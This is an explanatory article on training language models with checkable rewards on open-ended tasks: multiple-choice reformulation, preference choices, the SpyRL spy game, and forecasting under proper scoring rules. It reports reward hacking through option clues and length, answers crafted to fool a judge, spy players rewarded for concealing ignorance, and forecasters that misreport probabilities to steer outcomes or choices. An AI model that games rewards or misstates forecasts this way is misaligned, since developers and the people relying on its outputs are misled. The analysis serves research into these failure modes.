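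The effect varied considerably by language and model. Compared with the control, the full method gained 10 points in Hindi but only about 2 in Swahili and 3 in Japanese. On Korean medical tests, it raised Llama-3.2-3B from 22.7% to 28.3%, but Qwen2.5-3B only from 35.0% to 35.9%. Most of these tests are also multiple choice, so they are good evidence that training on the questions helps a model answer other questions about the subject, but little evidence about what it would write in free-form answers.

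### The right option for the wrong reason

A policy can often pick the right option without the reasoning the gap was supposed to require. In the sepsis item, the last sentence suggests that false alarms were a problem, which makes A and D unlikely. C can't be right because the alert missed ten cases. That leaves B, which the policy can choose without calculating what share of flagged patients had sepsis.

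Lu and colleagues observed this kind of elimination when they gave ProRL-1.5B-v2 only three options. Most questions became too easy because the model looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing steps. With nine options, elimination takes more text than the length limit comfortably allows. On over 70% of the nine-option mathematics questions, the model's 16 attempts included the mix of right and wrong answers that GRPO requires.

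That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that guessed at random would also get a mixture of right and wrong answers on about 85% of nine-option questions, given 16 attempts. The mixture shows that the questions aren't trivial, but the right attempts may not contain better reasoning than the wrong ones. Since the options come in random order, lucky guesses mostly add noise to training. Clues that point to the right option are worse because they push the policy toward relying on them.

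The printed examples contain several such clues. In one item from Lu and colleagues, a textbook solution explains how ammonia reacts with copper sulphate, and the missing step is the reaction of ammonia with water. The paper prints three of the wrong options, and two of them are unbalanced equations, so counting atoms is enough to reject them.

A medical item from Park and colleagues has an even easier shortcut. The passage is about side effects of certain cancer drugs, and the right option is about pneumonia. The sentence after the gap says that drug-induced pneumonia "may also arise" from other treatments. None of the eight wrong options mentions pneumonia, so matching that one word solves the question. Some of the wrong options also describe real side effects of these drugs, such as an underactive thyroid, and are wrong only because they weren't the sentence removed from the passage.

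Style can also reveal the right answer. In a question about an email authentication system, the right option has three sentences, while the first two wrong options have one each. A policy could learn to prefer the longest option, which would raise its reward without teaching it anything about email.

The filters deal with some of this. Lu and colleagues found that some gaps in web pages could be filled from the surrounding text, so they dropped every web-based question that the model got right in all 16 attempts. They did not filter the textbook and forum questions because they considered them hard enough. Park and colleagues filtered all of their domain questions, dropping those that a model got right in all eight attempts and the quarter with the shortest responses. For SmolLM3-3B, this cut 207,048 cybersecurity questions to 43,705. The short-response rule could have removed at most a quarter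 of the original set, so the 3B model probably answered more than half of the questions correctly in all eight attempts, even though each had nine options.

These filters give only limited protection against shortcuts. Removing questions that the policy always gets right mainly saves compute, since those questions produce no update. The harmful clues are the ones that work most of the time, but not always. If a clue leads to the right option nine times in ten, the question has an 81% chance of passing a filter based on 16 attempts, and training then reinforces the use of the clue. The filter also doesn't distinguish questions that are easy because of a clue from those the policy can easily answer from subject knowledge.

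A more direct check would be to show a model only the options, without the passage. If it still answered correctly much more often than one time in nine, it would be using its general knowledge or the style of the options, and the questions wouldn't be testing whether it could follow the passage.

### Choosing the better of two responses

A gap-filling question needs a text in which the missing part follows from the rest. Requests for stories or advice rarely come with one, but there are large collections that record which of two responses was preferred. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* describes how a team at the Chinese company Baidu turned about 20,000 such records into questions. Each record is a triple, consisting of a request, the chosen response and the rejected one. A made-up example:

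> Which is the better response to this request: "Tell my neighbour that her dog barks at night"?
>
> A. "Your dog keeps me awake. Please deal with it."
>
> B. "You may not know this because you work nights, but Biscuit barks from about eleven until two. Could we talk about it this weekend?"

Suppose the collection records B as the preferred response. The policy reasons about both responses, gives its answer as a boxed letter, and gets a reward of 1 for B or 0 for A. The order of the responses is random, so always answering B earns no extra reward on average.

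The program can verify with certainty that the policy picked the response marked as chosen in the collection, but, as with the two sepsis memos, it can't verify that this response is actually better. Any bias in the recorded preferences, such as a preference for longer or more flattering responses, becomes part of the answer key.

Selecting for difficulty can increase the share of faulty answer keys. The team kept only questions that the model got right at most 85% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 pairs have the preference recorded the wrong way round, and the model reliably picks the better response in 600 of the 900 sound pairs, the filter removes those 600. The faulty pairs stay because the model is marked wrong for picking the better response, which makes them look hard. The share of faulty keys then rises from 10% to 25%. In these pairs, the rare attempt that picks the worse response gets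 the largest advantage in its group.

Training only on such choices had a further side effect, which the team calls a collapse of response lengths. Reasoning models write out their thinking first and then a response. When the response only has to name a letter, nothing rewards the model for writing more than that. The team reports that responses stayed far shorter than in ordinary reward-model training, which restricted how the model answered. (The lengths it plots come from the training questions, where a one-letter answer is what the prompt asks for. They don't show directly how short the model's stories or advice became.)

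To counter this, the team mixed a reward model back in. The combined objective is

$$J = E\big[V(\text{choice}, \text{key})\big] + \alpha \, E\big[R(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $V$ is the exact check, $R$ is the reward model's score for a full response $y$ to a request $x$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The second term uses only about 1,000 requests, or 5% of a collection of 20,000. Its job is to keep the policy in practice at writing full responses.

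The main results are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, averaged over seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following. The team experimented with two sets of requests, one from the preference records and the other a more varied set of general requests that included role-play and creative writing.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 32.66 |
| Direct preference optimization on the recorded pairs | 33.77 |
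| Reward model, requests from the records | 33.85 |
| Choices, plus reward model on 5% of those requests | 35.60 |
| Reward model, general requests | 37.47 |
| Choices, plus reward model on 5% of the general requests | 40.76 |

The main result is a score of 40.76, compared with 37.47 for reward-model training, a gain of 3.29 points. Almost half of the gain comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. Both methods produced responses of about the same length, so the gain probably isn't due only to a judge favoring longer text.

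The table also contains a larger difference that isn't in the headline. The runs that scored 35.60 and 40.76, a gap of 5.16 points, used the same multiple-choice questions and differed only in which 1,000 or so requests the reward model scored. The part of the training meant to preserve response length evidently also had a large effect on the score. The main results include no run with only the multiple-choice questions and none with only the small set of reward-model requests, so they can't show how much each part contributed.

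The same problem affects the comparison with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. It scored 33.77 on the same pairs, and the team concludes that learning to compare responses works better than imitating the preferred ones. But direct preference optimization had no help from a reward model on general requests. The fairer comparison is with the score of 35.60, which is 1.83 points higher than that of direct preference optimization.

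On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which doesn't write out its thinking before a response, the method scored 38.42, only 0.50 points above reward-model training (37.92), and it did worse on three of the seven benchmarks. The team suggests that a model needs strong reasoning to benefit. This makes sense because practice at comparing responses mostly changes how a reasoning model thinks before it answers, and the model can use the same kind of thinking to plan its own response. A model that starts writing straight away has no planning stage to improve. Still, the evidence comes from only one non-reasoning model and two reasoning models, and the smaller reasoning model gained 2.30 points.

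### Finding the spy

In both constructions so far, the policy judges texts that already exist. In SpyRL, the voting game that Wang and colleagues designed, the policy also has to do the original task. It follows the party game *Who Is the Spy?*, and a round goes like this:

1. Four players receive a document, and a fifth, the spy, receives a copy with part of it hidden. All five are copies of the same model.
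2. Every player performs the task, such as summarising the document.
3. Every player sees all five texts and votes for the one that it thinks the spy wrote.
4. The program compares the votes with its record of who the spy was.

In a made-up example, the players summarize a council report that reads, "The bridge closed in March after inspectors found rust in two cables. Repairs will cost £4 million and last until June." The spy's copy omits the inspectors' finding. Four summaries mention the rust, but the spy's says the bridge closed "for scheduled repairs", so players with the full report can see which summary is missing something. A player who had the full report but left out the rust would also attract votes, which pushes every player to write a good summary.

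A vote for the spy earns the voter 1, and any other vote earns 0. The reward for writing depends on how many votes each text received. If the spy $u$ gets $m_u$ votes, ordinary player $j$ gets $m_j$, and the $n_c$ ordinary players get $\bar{m}_c$ on average, the rewards are

$$r_u = -\beta\,(m_u - \bar{m}_c), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{n_c}(m_u - \bar{m}_c) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar{m}_c)$$

Suppose the spy gets three votes, two ordinary players get one each, and the other two get none. With $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1, the spy's reward is −2.5. The ordinary players with one vote get 0.125 each, and those with none get 1.125 each. The five rewards always add up to zero, so one player's reward can rise only if another's falls.

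Only the voting reward is checked against a known answer. The writing reward counts other models' opinions, and the paper's algorithm listing labels it "non-verifiable". SpyRL therefore still uses model judges to score open-ended writing, but it adds a way to train those judges on a question with a known answer. Training alternates between the two roles, improving the voting until about 90% of votes are right, then the writing until about 40% are wrong.

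The spy tends to do worse because of what it can't see, however well it writes, so the method subtracts each role's usual reward before updating the model. This correction is essential. In the mathematical version of the game, the average score of Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks rose from 41.4 to 50.4 with it and fell to 37.5 without it. (The model card for *SpyRL Qwen3 8B Math* describes that version: each player invents and solves a problem based on a web document, and the spy's copy has 40% of the text hidden.)

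GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries and stories with those of other models. In a separate blind test, ten PhD students ranked stories written in response to 400 prompts. These are SpyRL's win rates, in percent, when training started from Qwen3-4B. The two numbers for stories come from two collections of prompts.

| Opponent | Summaries, GPT-4o | Stories, GPT-4o | Stories, people |
|---|---|---|---|
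| Untrained model | 68 to 80 | 81 and 75 | 80 and 85 |
| R-Zero | 68 to 87 | 79 and 75 | 79 and 81 |
| Absolute Zero | 65 to 78 | 76 and 71 | 74 and 72 |

The agreement between GPT-4o and the students is the most convincing part of these results. The comparisons with R-Zero and Absolute Zero are weaker evidence, because both are self-play methods that depend on checkable answers and wouldn't be expected to help much with stories. Models trained on scores from a rubric grader were a harder test. SpyRL won 59% and 56% of the comparisons when the grader was Qwen3.5-27B. It won 49% and 48% when the grader was GPT-4o, which is roughly a tie, though GPT-4o also judged the comparisons. The GPT-4o grader cost about $900 to run, while SpyRL needs no outside grader.

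To test how closely votes track quality, Wang and colleagues ran 100 games each for stories and summaries and had GPT-4o rank the five texts in each game. Texts with more votes ranked lower on average. But some of this correlation would appear even if voters couldn't judge quality among equally informed players, because the text hidden from the spy makes its output worse, and the spy attracts votes because of what is missing. A correlation among the four ordinary players would be stronger evidence, since voters have to distinguish good writing from mediocre writing among those players.

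There is also some doubt about what voters look for in the story game. According to the main description, the spy sees the writing prompt with 20% hidden, but the printed instructions tell players that the spy received no prompt. In that case, a voter could look for the story that ignores the prompt, however well written it is.

One player in five is a spy, and a spy gets a higher reward when it hides its ignorance. Wang and colleagues say that this stage of training encourages texts that are "both higher-quality and more deceptive". Filling a gap with something plausible is harmless in a story but a serious fault in a summary of a government report. They evaluated the summaries using GPT-4o's preferences and word overlap with reference summaries, neither of which directly counts invented facts.

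### Does learning to choose teach a model to write?

The game separates choosing from producing, so Wang and colleagues could train each one without the other. They used the mathematical version with Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MATH-500 after 100 rounds:

| What training changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 |
| Voting only | 69.2 |
| Writing only, with the voters frozen | 72.3 |
| Both, but with no spy | 71.6 |
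| Both | 79.5 |

Training the model only to vote improved its answers by one point, which is well within the noise for 500 problems. Training it only to write, with fixed voters, improved them by four points before the gains levelled off, because the voters could no longer tell the improved texts apart. Training both skills improved the answers by eleven points. In this experiment, learning to vote did almost nothing directly to improve the model's writing, but it made the model a better source of rewards for that writing.

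The experiment has limits. The paper describes the voter and the writer as policies with separate parameters. If their weights were separate, training the voter could not have changed the writer, and we could learn little from the result about transfer within one model. Spotting a text based on an incomplete document is also a narrower skill than recognising good advice.

The Baidu results suggest the opposite, since a policy that spent most of its training on choices got better at writing. The team also reports substantial improvement in early runs on choices alone. But the policy with the reported scores was also rewarded for writing, and changing the writing requests shifted the average score by more than the method's lead over reward-model training. The other studies also used a mix of tasks. Lu and colleagues kept the existing RLVR tasks in their main runs. Park and colleagues drew 40%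 of their prompts from general questions, partly to stop the model from overfitting to the multiple-choice format, and found this more stable than training on the new questions alone.

Even practice at producing one kind of text doesn't necessarily help a model write another. Qwen3-4B won only 41% of story comparisons with its untrained version after training on the mathematical game, and 59% after training on summaries. After training on stories, it won 52% to 56% of summary comparisons, but that gain may not be real, because GPT-4o gave the untrained model up to 55% when comparing it with itself. If writing one kind of text helps this little with another, practice at choosing between finished texts is unlikely to replace practice at writing them.

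## How does a forecast earn a reward once the event is known?

A forecasting question, such as the one about FDA clearance of a sepsis monitor, gets its answer key from the event itself, whereas the tasks in the previous section needed someone to make the key by hiding a passage, recording a preference or choosing a spy. The key is only a yes or no, but the policy answers with a probability, and a single event can't show whether 70% was the right number. The reward formula must therefore give the policy its highest average reward when it reports the probability that the evidence supports.

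### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast $r$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, so training uses the negative of the score as the reward. On the FDA question, which resolved as yes, a forecast of 70% gets a reward of −0.09 and a forecast of 40% gets −0.36.

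If the event's true probability is $p$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when $r = p$, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. This makes the score *strictly proper*. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 1.0.

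Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome is essential. Without it, if an event had a 70% chance of happening, the honest forecast of 0.7 would lose 0.42 on average and a forecast of 1.0 would lose only 0.30, so training would push every forecast to 0 or 1.

The term $p(1-p)$ is the loss that remains even for a perfect forecaster. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and nearly zero for an almost certain event, so Brier scores can be compared only when they come from the same questions.

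### Scoring an answer in the policy's own words

Many questions about the future don't have yes-or-no answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model names one answer and states its confidence $q$ in that answer. A matching judge then compares the answer with the one in a later news report.

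For a question with many possible answers, the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of them. The policy has given a probability for only one, so the formula treats the others as having probability zero. A right answer then loses $(1-q)^2$. A wrong answer loses $q^2$, plus 1 because the true answer got no probability at all. Subtracting each loss from 1 gives the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

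If the named answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The policy also does best by naming the most likely answer, since an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

On hard questions, though, $p^2$ is tiny. A best guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns exactly 0. The guess's expected reward turns negative once the stated confidence exceeds twice the true probability. A policy that reports 15% confidence in its 5% guess expects −0.0075 and would do better to answer "Unknown". Even a correct guess at 5% confidence earns only 0.0975, so training only weakly reinforces the reasoning that produced it.

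Chandak and colleagues therefore add 1 to the reward for a right answer, which makes the expected reward $p + 2pq - q^2$. The added term, $p$, doesn't depend on $q$, so the best confidence is still $p$. The 5% guess is now worth 0.0525, 21 times as much as before.

They trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards and compared the results on 207 validation questions:

- Accuracy alone gave badly calibrated confidence. The average score under the formula for $R$ was negative, worse than always reporting zero confidence.
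- The Brier reward alone fixed the confidence but improved accuracy less. The policy answered "Unknown", with confidence near zero, in about 40% of samples.
- The sum of the two gave the highest accuracy, with a Brier score about equal to that of the Brier reward alone. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples.

Part of the accuracy gain may come from guesses that replaced "Unknown". If the policy guesses on an extra 36% of samples and 5% of those guesses are right, accuracy rises by 1.8 points without any improvement in forecasting. The Brier score would rise by only about 0.001, which would fit the finding that it stayed level. The guesses are still useful in training, because a group of responses that are all "Unknown" produces no update.

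The accuracy term also increases the reward for wrong answers that the judge accepts. At 5% confidence, such an answer earns 1.0975 with the term and 0.0975 without it, so the policy has more to gain from answers that fool the judge.

### Training on Polymarket questions

Yes-or-no questions don't need a judge to decide whether an answer matches the outcome. For *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 such questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and collected news headlines from before that date. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B read the question and the headlines, reasoned, and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score, and a response without a readable probability got −1, the worst possible reward.

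They compared several training algorithms, including standard GRPO, a modified GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward. They then trained further models with about 100,000 machine-generated questions added. The test set had 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved:

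| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

(Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, after sorting the forecasts into ten bins.)

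Training closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market. The ReMax ensemble also beat o1, a much larger model, by a statistically significant margin. Modified GRPO had a similar lead over o1, but it was not significant. Combining several forecasts helps even without training, so it may account for some of the ensemble's lead. In a later experiment with another model, taking the median of five forecasts improved the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179.

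Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting. For each question, they bought one share on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast and paid an extra cent for costs. The ReMax ensemble earned $52 on $433 of bets, Modified GRPO earned $54 on $428, and o1 earned $39. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit if its forecasts contain information that the price doesn't reflect. Nearly all of the ensemble's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. When the market strongly favored one outcome, betting against it did no better than chance.

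The profits are weaker evidence than the Brier scores. Every model made money, including the untrained one, even when it had to bet on all the questions. The simulation used the last quoted price, and a real trader might not have been able to buy at that price.

Training also caused problems that the final scores don't show. Standard GRPO without safeguards put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance, one response described this as extremely unlikely and gave a forecast of 0.000. Another read, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Modified GRPO put only 7.9% of its forecasts in the extreme ranges, but some of its responses switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. For the larger runs, the team deducted reward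 for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations, which reduced both problems but didn't eliminate them.

### How GRPO turns an honest score into overconfidence

Since the Brier score is proper, the overconfidence must come from what GRPO does with it. Take an event with a probability of 0.9 and a group of two responses, one forecasting 0.9 and the other 1.0. If the event happens, they lose 0.01 and 0, so the forecast of 1.0 is slightly better. If it doesn't happen, they lose 0.81 and 1, so the forecast of 0.9 is much better. On average, the honest forecast wins by

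$$0.1 \times 0.19 - 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.010$$

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which in a group of two gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference between them. The forecast of 1.0 gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 once, for an average advantage of +0.8. The rare miss loses 19 times as much reward as the usual gain adds, but the division removes this difference in size, so training now favours certainty.

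Larger groups distort the reward less crudely but in the same direction. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out what standard GRPO aims at when the group is very large. If $q(k)$ is the true probability of outcome $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the policy's rewards when $k$ happens, the update pulls the forecast toward

$$\tilde{q}(k) = \frac{q(k)/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q(j)/\sigma_j}$$

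instead of toward $q(k)$. Suppose the policy's forecasts of a yes-or-no event lie close together around $r$. Under the Brier score, the spread of rewards is then proportional to $1-r$ if the event happens and to $r$ if it doesn't. The formula therefore multiplies the true odds by $r/(1-r)$. For an event with a probability of 0.9, the true odds are 9 to 1. When the forecasts are honest, the update pulls them toward odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Once they get there, the target is 729 to 1. For any event that is more likely than not, this continues until the forecast reaches the top of the scale, and for unlikely events it ends at the bottom.

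Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this in a simulation. They created 20 categories of questions, each with its own true probability, and trained a minimal model to report a number between 0.01 and 0.99. With standard GRPO, the reports went to 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and to 0.01 for every category below it. Without the division, the reports matched the true probabilities.

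The same thing happened when a language model, Qwen3-4B, learned to predict the results of real experiments. It had to say whether disturbing one gene would have a strong effect on a given pattern of gene activity in cells. Calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO, but at most 0.04 with GRPO without the division and with two other algorithms. Accuracy was almost the same for all four, at 67% to 68%, because raising a forecast from 0.7 to 0.99 doesn't change which answer it favors. Ye and colleagues likewise found that the division harmed the probabilities but left the accuracy of the top answer largely unchanged, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

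With three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes. Subtracting the group's mean causes no such distortion, since it only scales the average update by $1 - 1/G$ for a group of $G$ responses. The remedy is therefore to leave out the division, as Chandak and colleagues also did.

### Which proper score works best?

The Brier score is one of many proper scores. In theory they all favour the same honest forecast, but they differ in how much they penalise a particular error. If an event happens, lowering its forecast from 10% to 1% adds 0.17 to the loss under the Brier score, where the worst possible loss is 1. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Under this score, the same change adds 2.3 to the loss, which is a third of the worst possible loss when forecasts can't go below 0.1%.

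Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether such differences matter in training. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions, using GRPO without the division and changing only the score. Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, which pays

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r)^2}}$$

if the event happens and the same with $1-r$ on top if it doesn't. The other two came from the beta family, in which the loss is

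$$\int_r^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if the event happens,} \qquad \int_0^r t\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if it doesn't}$$

The weight $w(t)$ sets how much the score depends on whether the forecast is on the right side of the threshold $t$. A constant weight gives the Brier score, up to a scale factor. A Beta(2,8) weight is concentrated on low probabilities, and a Beta(8,8) weight is concentrated near one half.

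These are the results on 965 new questions, with five forecasts for each:

| Training score | Brier score | Calibration error | Area under the curve | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
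| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who answered 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. Training with any of the five improved on the original model, and four of them scored within 0.004 of each other. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because less than 1% of its weight lies below a probability of 0.2. It hardly distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%, even though most of these events didn't happen and so called for low forecasts.

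The model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and the best area under the curve, but it lost both leads when the team trained three models with the Brier score and three with the logarithmic score. The logarithmic models had an average Brier score of 0.1651, compared with 0.1662 for the Brier models, and the areas under the curve were identical. The difference between those averages was smaller than the differences between models trained the same way, which were as large as 0.005. The logarithmic models were still better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.043 compared with 0.066.

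A statistical model of the errors did show a stable difference. The model separates *bias* (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), *information* (how well they track what happens) and *noise* (random variation). Across the three runs, the Brier-trained models had more information, while those trained with the logarithmic score had less bias and noise. This could matter in practice, because averaging several forecasts reduces noise but can't add information. The advantages nearly cancel in the Brier score, though, and the separation depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

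When building a forecaster, removing the division therefore matters more than choosing between the Brier and logarithmic scores. Many RLVR set-ups also penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. This penalty weakens the guarantee of honesty too, because training then balances forecast quality against staying close to that model. Turtel and colleagues left the penalty out for this reason.

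### One outcome is a noisy label

A proper score gives the better forecast a higher reward only on average. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and two responses forecast 0.7 and 0.6. The better forecast scores higher if the event happens and lower if it doesn't, so three times in ten the update favours the worse one. The better forecast's average lead is 0.01, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take roughly 340 similar questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error. Sampling more responses to the same question doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

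*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that important events often lack 340 similar cases. A presidential election comes once every four years, and each has its own circumstances. The paper suggests using the market price as a second label. If the market price is 0.65 when the true probability is 0.7, its squared error is 0.0025, while a single outcome has a variance of 0.21. If the market makes the same error on every comparable question, the average outcome is a better guide than the price only when there are more than 84 outcomes.

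A policy trained only on market prices would have trouble beating the market, so Lee and colleagues recommend combining prices with outcomes. They describe earlier work that counted a forecast as correct if it was between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% was correct. These labels are less noisy, but they exist only for questions people have bet on.

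Scoring forecasts from several dates also gets more from each event. AlphaBet trains a model that searches a dated news archive and forecasts the same event repeatedly as evidence arrives, so 1,028 events supplied 3,965 forecasting tasks. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, this worked better than using one date per event. Using several dates gives the policy practice with different amounts of evidence, but it doesn't create 3,965 independent outcomes. If an election has a surprising result, sound forecasts from every date score poorly.

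The noise affects the reasoning as well as the number. Suppose one response to the FDA question forecasts 95% because "regulators approve anything with AI in it", and another forecasts 70% after considering the company's evidence and the usual review time. The FDA granted clearance, so the first loses 0.0025 and the second loses 0.09. The update makes the first response more likely, including its bad reason. A wrong argument rarely produces the right number in mathematics, but a careless argument can score well in forecasting if it favors the outcome that occurs.

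Lee and colleagues conclude that a policy can earn higher rewards by making extreme forecasts without justification. This is true for a single question, but over many new questions, unjustified certainty gets a worse Brier score on average than honest forecasts. This correction can fail when many outcomes share a cause. If most of the training questions about the economy come from a boom, optimistic reasoning earns rewards on all of those, and the policy may learn that optimism is usually right.

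It also fails when the policy sees a question twice, because the policy can then earn the highest reward by repeating the memorized outcome without reasoning. In the Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues showed each question only once, in date order, because further passes led to severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues made five passes through their questions, yet their model improved on events from later months. A yes or no may be easier to memorize than a name, or Chandak and colleagues' larger set of varied questions may have helped, but neither paper tests these explanations.

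Lee and colleagues suggest two ways to reward sound reasoning more directly. One is to have a language model grade it, which would bring back the judge and its false positives. The other keeps the checking objective by having the policy also answer related questions, such as whether the company will publish new trial results or whether the regulator will clear a similar device first. A response based on a bad general rule is less likely to get all of these right. They propose this without testing it, and each related question would also need a known outcome.

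### When the forecast changes the event

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the forecast doesn't affect what happens. A widely read forecast can. Suppose that publishing a forecast $r$ that a bank will fail makes some customers withdraw their money, so the probability of failure becomes $0.2 + 0.5r$. One forecast is consistent with its own effect: if the forecaster reports 0.4, the probability is 0.4. Its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. A report of 0 makes the probability 0.2, and the expected loss is only 0.20. In general, the expected loss in this example is

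$$0.2 + 0.1r$$

so lower reports always score better. The best-scoring forecast says that failure is impossible when it has a 20% chance. It is inaccurate, but it also makes the event more predictable, and the score rewards that too.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast isn't the best-scoring one. When the probability of a yes-or-no event changes linearly with the forecast, the best-scoring report under the Brier score can be off by at most half the slope, which is 25 percentage points in the bank example and would be 5 points if the slope were 0.1. For two outcomes, special scores can make the error as small as one likes, but they have to make accuracy enormously more important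 at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

The incentive can also favour forecasts that lead to worse outcomes. In the paper's own bank-run example, the forecast affects the chance of a run in a more complicated way, and three forecasts are self-consistent, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, 0.09, even though the bank is fairly safe in the first case and will probably collapse in the second. Reporting that a run is certain gives the lowest expected loss, 0.054, because by the paper's formula that report makes a run 94.6% likely.

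A policy can't gain by influencing events when it trains on ones that have already resolved, as in the experiments above. The outcome is fixed before the policy writes anything, and every response in the group is scored against that same outcome.

Live training is different if the developer publishes each forecast, waits, and rewards it according to what followed, because the forecast can influence the outcome. If a policy published failure probabilities for thousands of small banks, those given a probability of 0 would fail less often than those given 0.4. The forecasts of 0 would also score better on average, so reinforcement learning would favour them, even if the policy didn't understand its influence.

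The problem disappears if each update treats the outcomes as given. Suppose the developer publishes a forecast of 0 for every bank, sees 20% of them fail, and trains the policy to predict that rate. The next forecast is 0.2, after which 30% fail, then 0.3, after which 35% fail, and the forecasts continue toward 0.4, the honest answer. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures end at self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. GRPO can also work this way if it compares all the responses in a group with the outcome that followed a single published forecast. However, the process can reach different self-consistent forecasts depending on where it starts, so it could still settle on the 90% bank run.

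A related difficulty arises with advice, because people often ask what would happen under each of several options and then choose one, and only the chosen option produces an outcome to score. Suppose a hospital wants the probability that each of two alert systems will cut sepsis deaths, and will install only one. The forecaster's honest estimates are 60% for the first and 10% for the second, with expected losses of 0.24 and 0.09. By reporting 5% for the first instead, the forecaster steers the hospital to the second and lowers its expected loss from 0.24 to 0.09, and the false forecast is never scored.

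*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes using several forecasters in zero-sum competition, so that one can gain only what another loses. The forecasters then have no shared benefit from steering the hospital to the more predictable system, and a rival can gain by correcting the false 5%. Another solution is to choose at random occasionally, so that every option is sometimes tried and its outcome observed, but few hospitals would install a system they expect to be worse just to encourage honest forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still lists feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes as a problem for future work.

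## Where do forecasting questions come from, and what do models learn from them?

To train with the scores described in the previous section, a developer needs thousands of forecasting questions whose outcomes are unavailable to the policy. These can come from prediction markets, past news, or events that haven't happened yet.

People write prediction market questions before the event, and the price records what the crowd believed at the time. But there are too few of these questions for large training runs, and they reflect what people like to bet on. Chandak and colleagues point out that Polymarket has many questions about cryptocurrency prices, Kalshi about sport, and Manifold about its users' personal lives. Most market questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that reasons poorly has a good chance of earning a reward.

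A language model can write many questions from old news articles, but it has access to the outcomes, and the wording of its questions can reveal them. Questions about future events avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet, but training has to wait for the events to happen.

### From a news article to a training question

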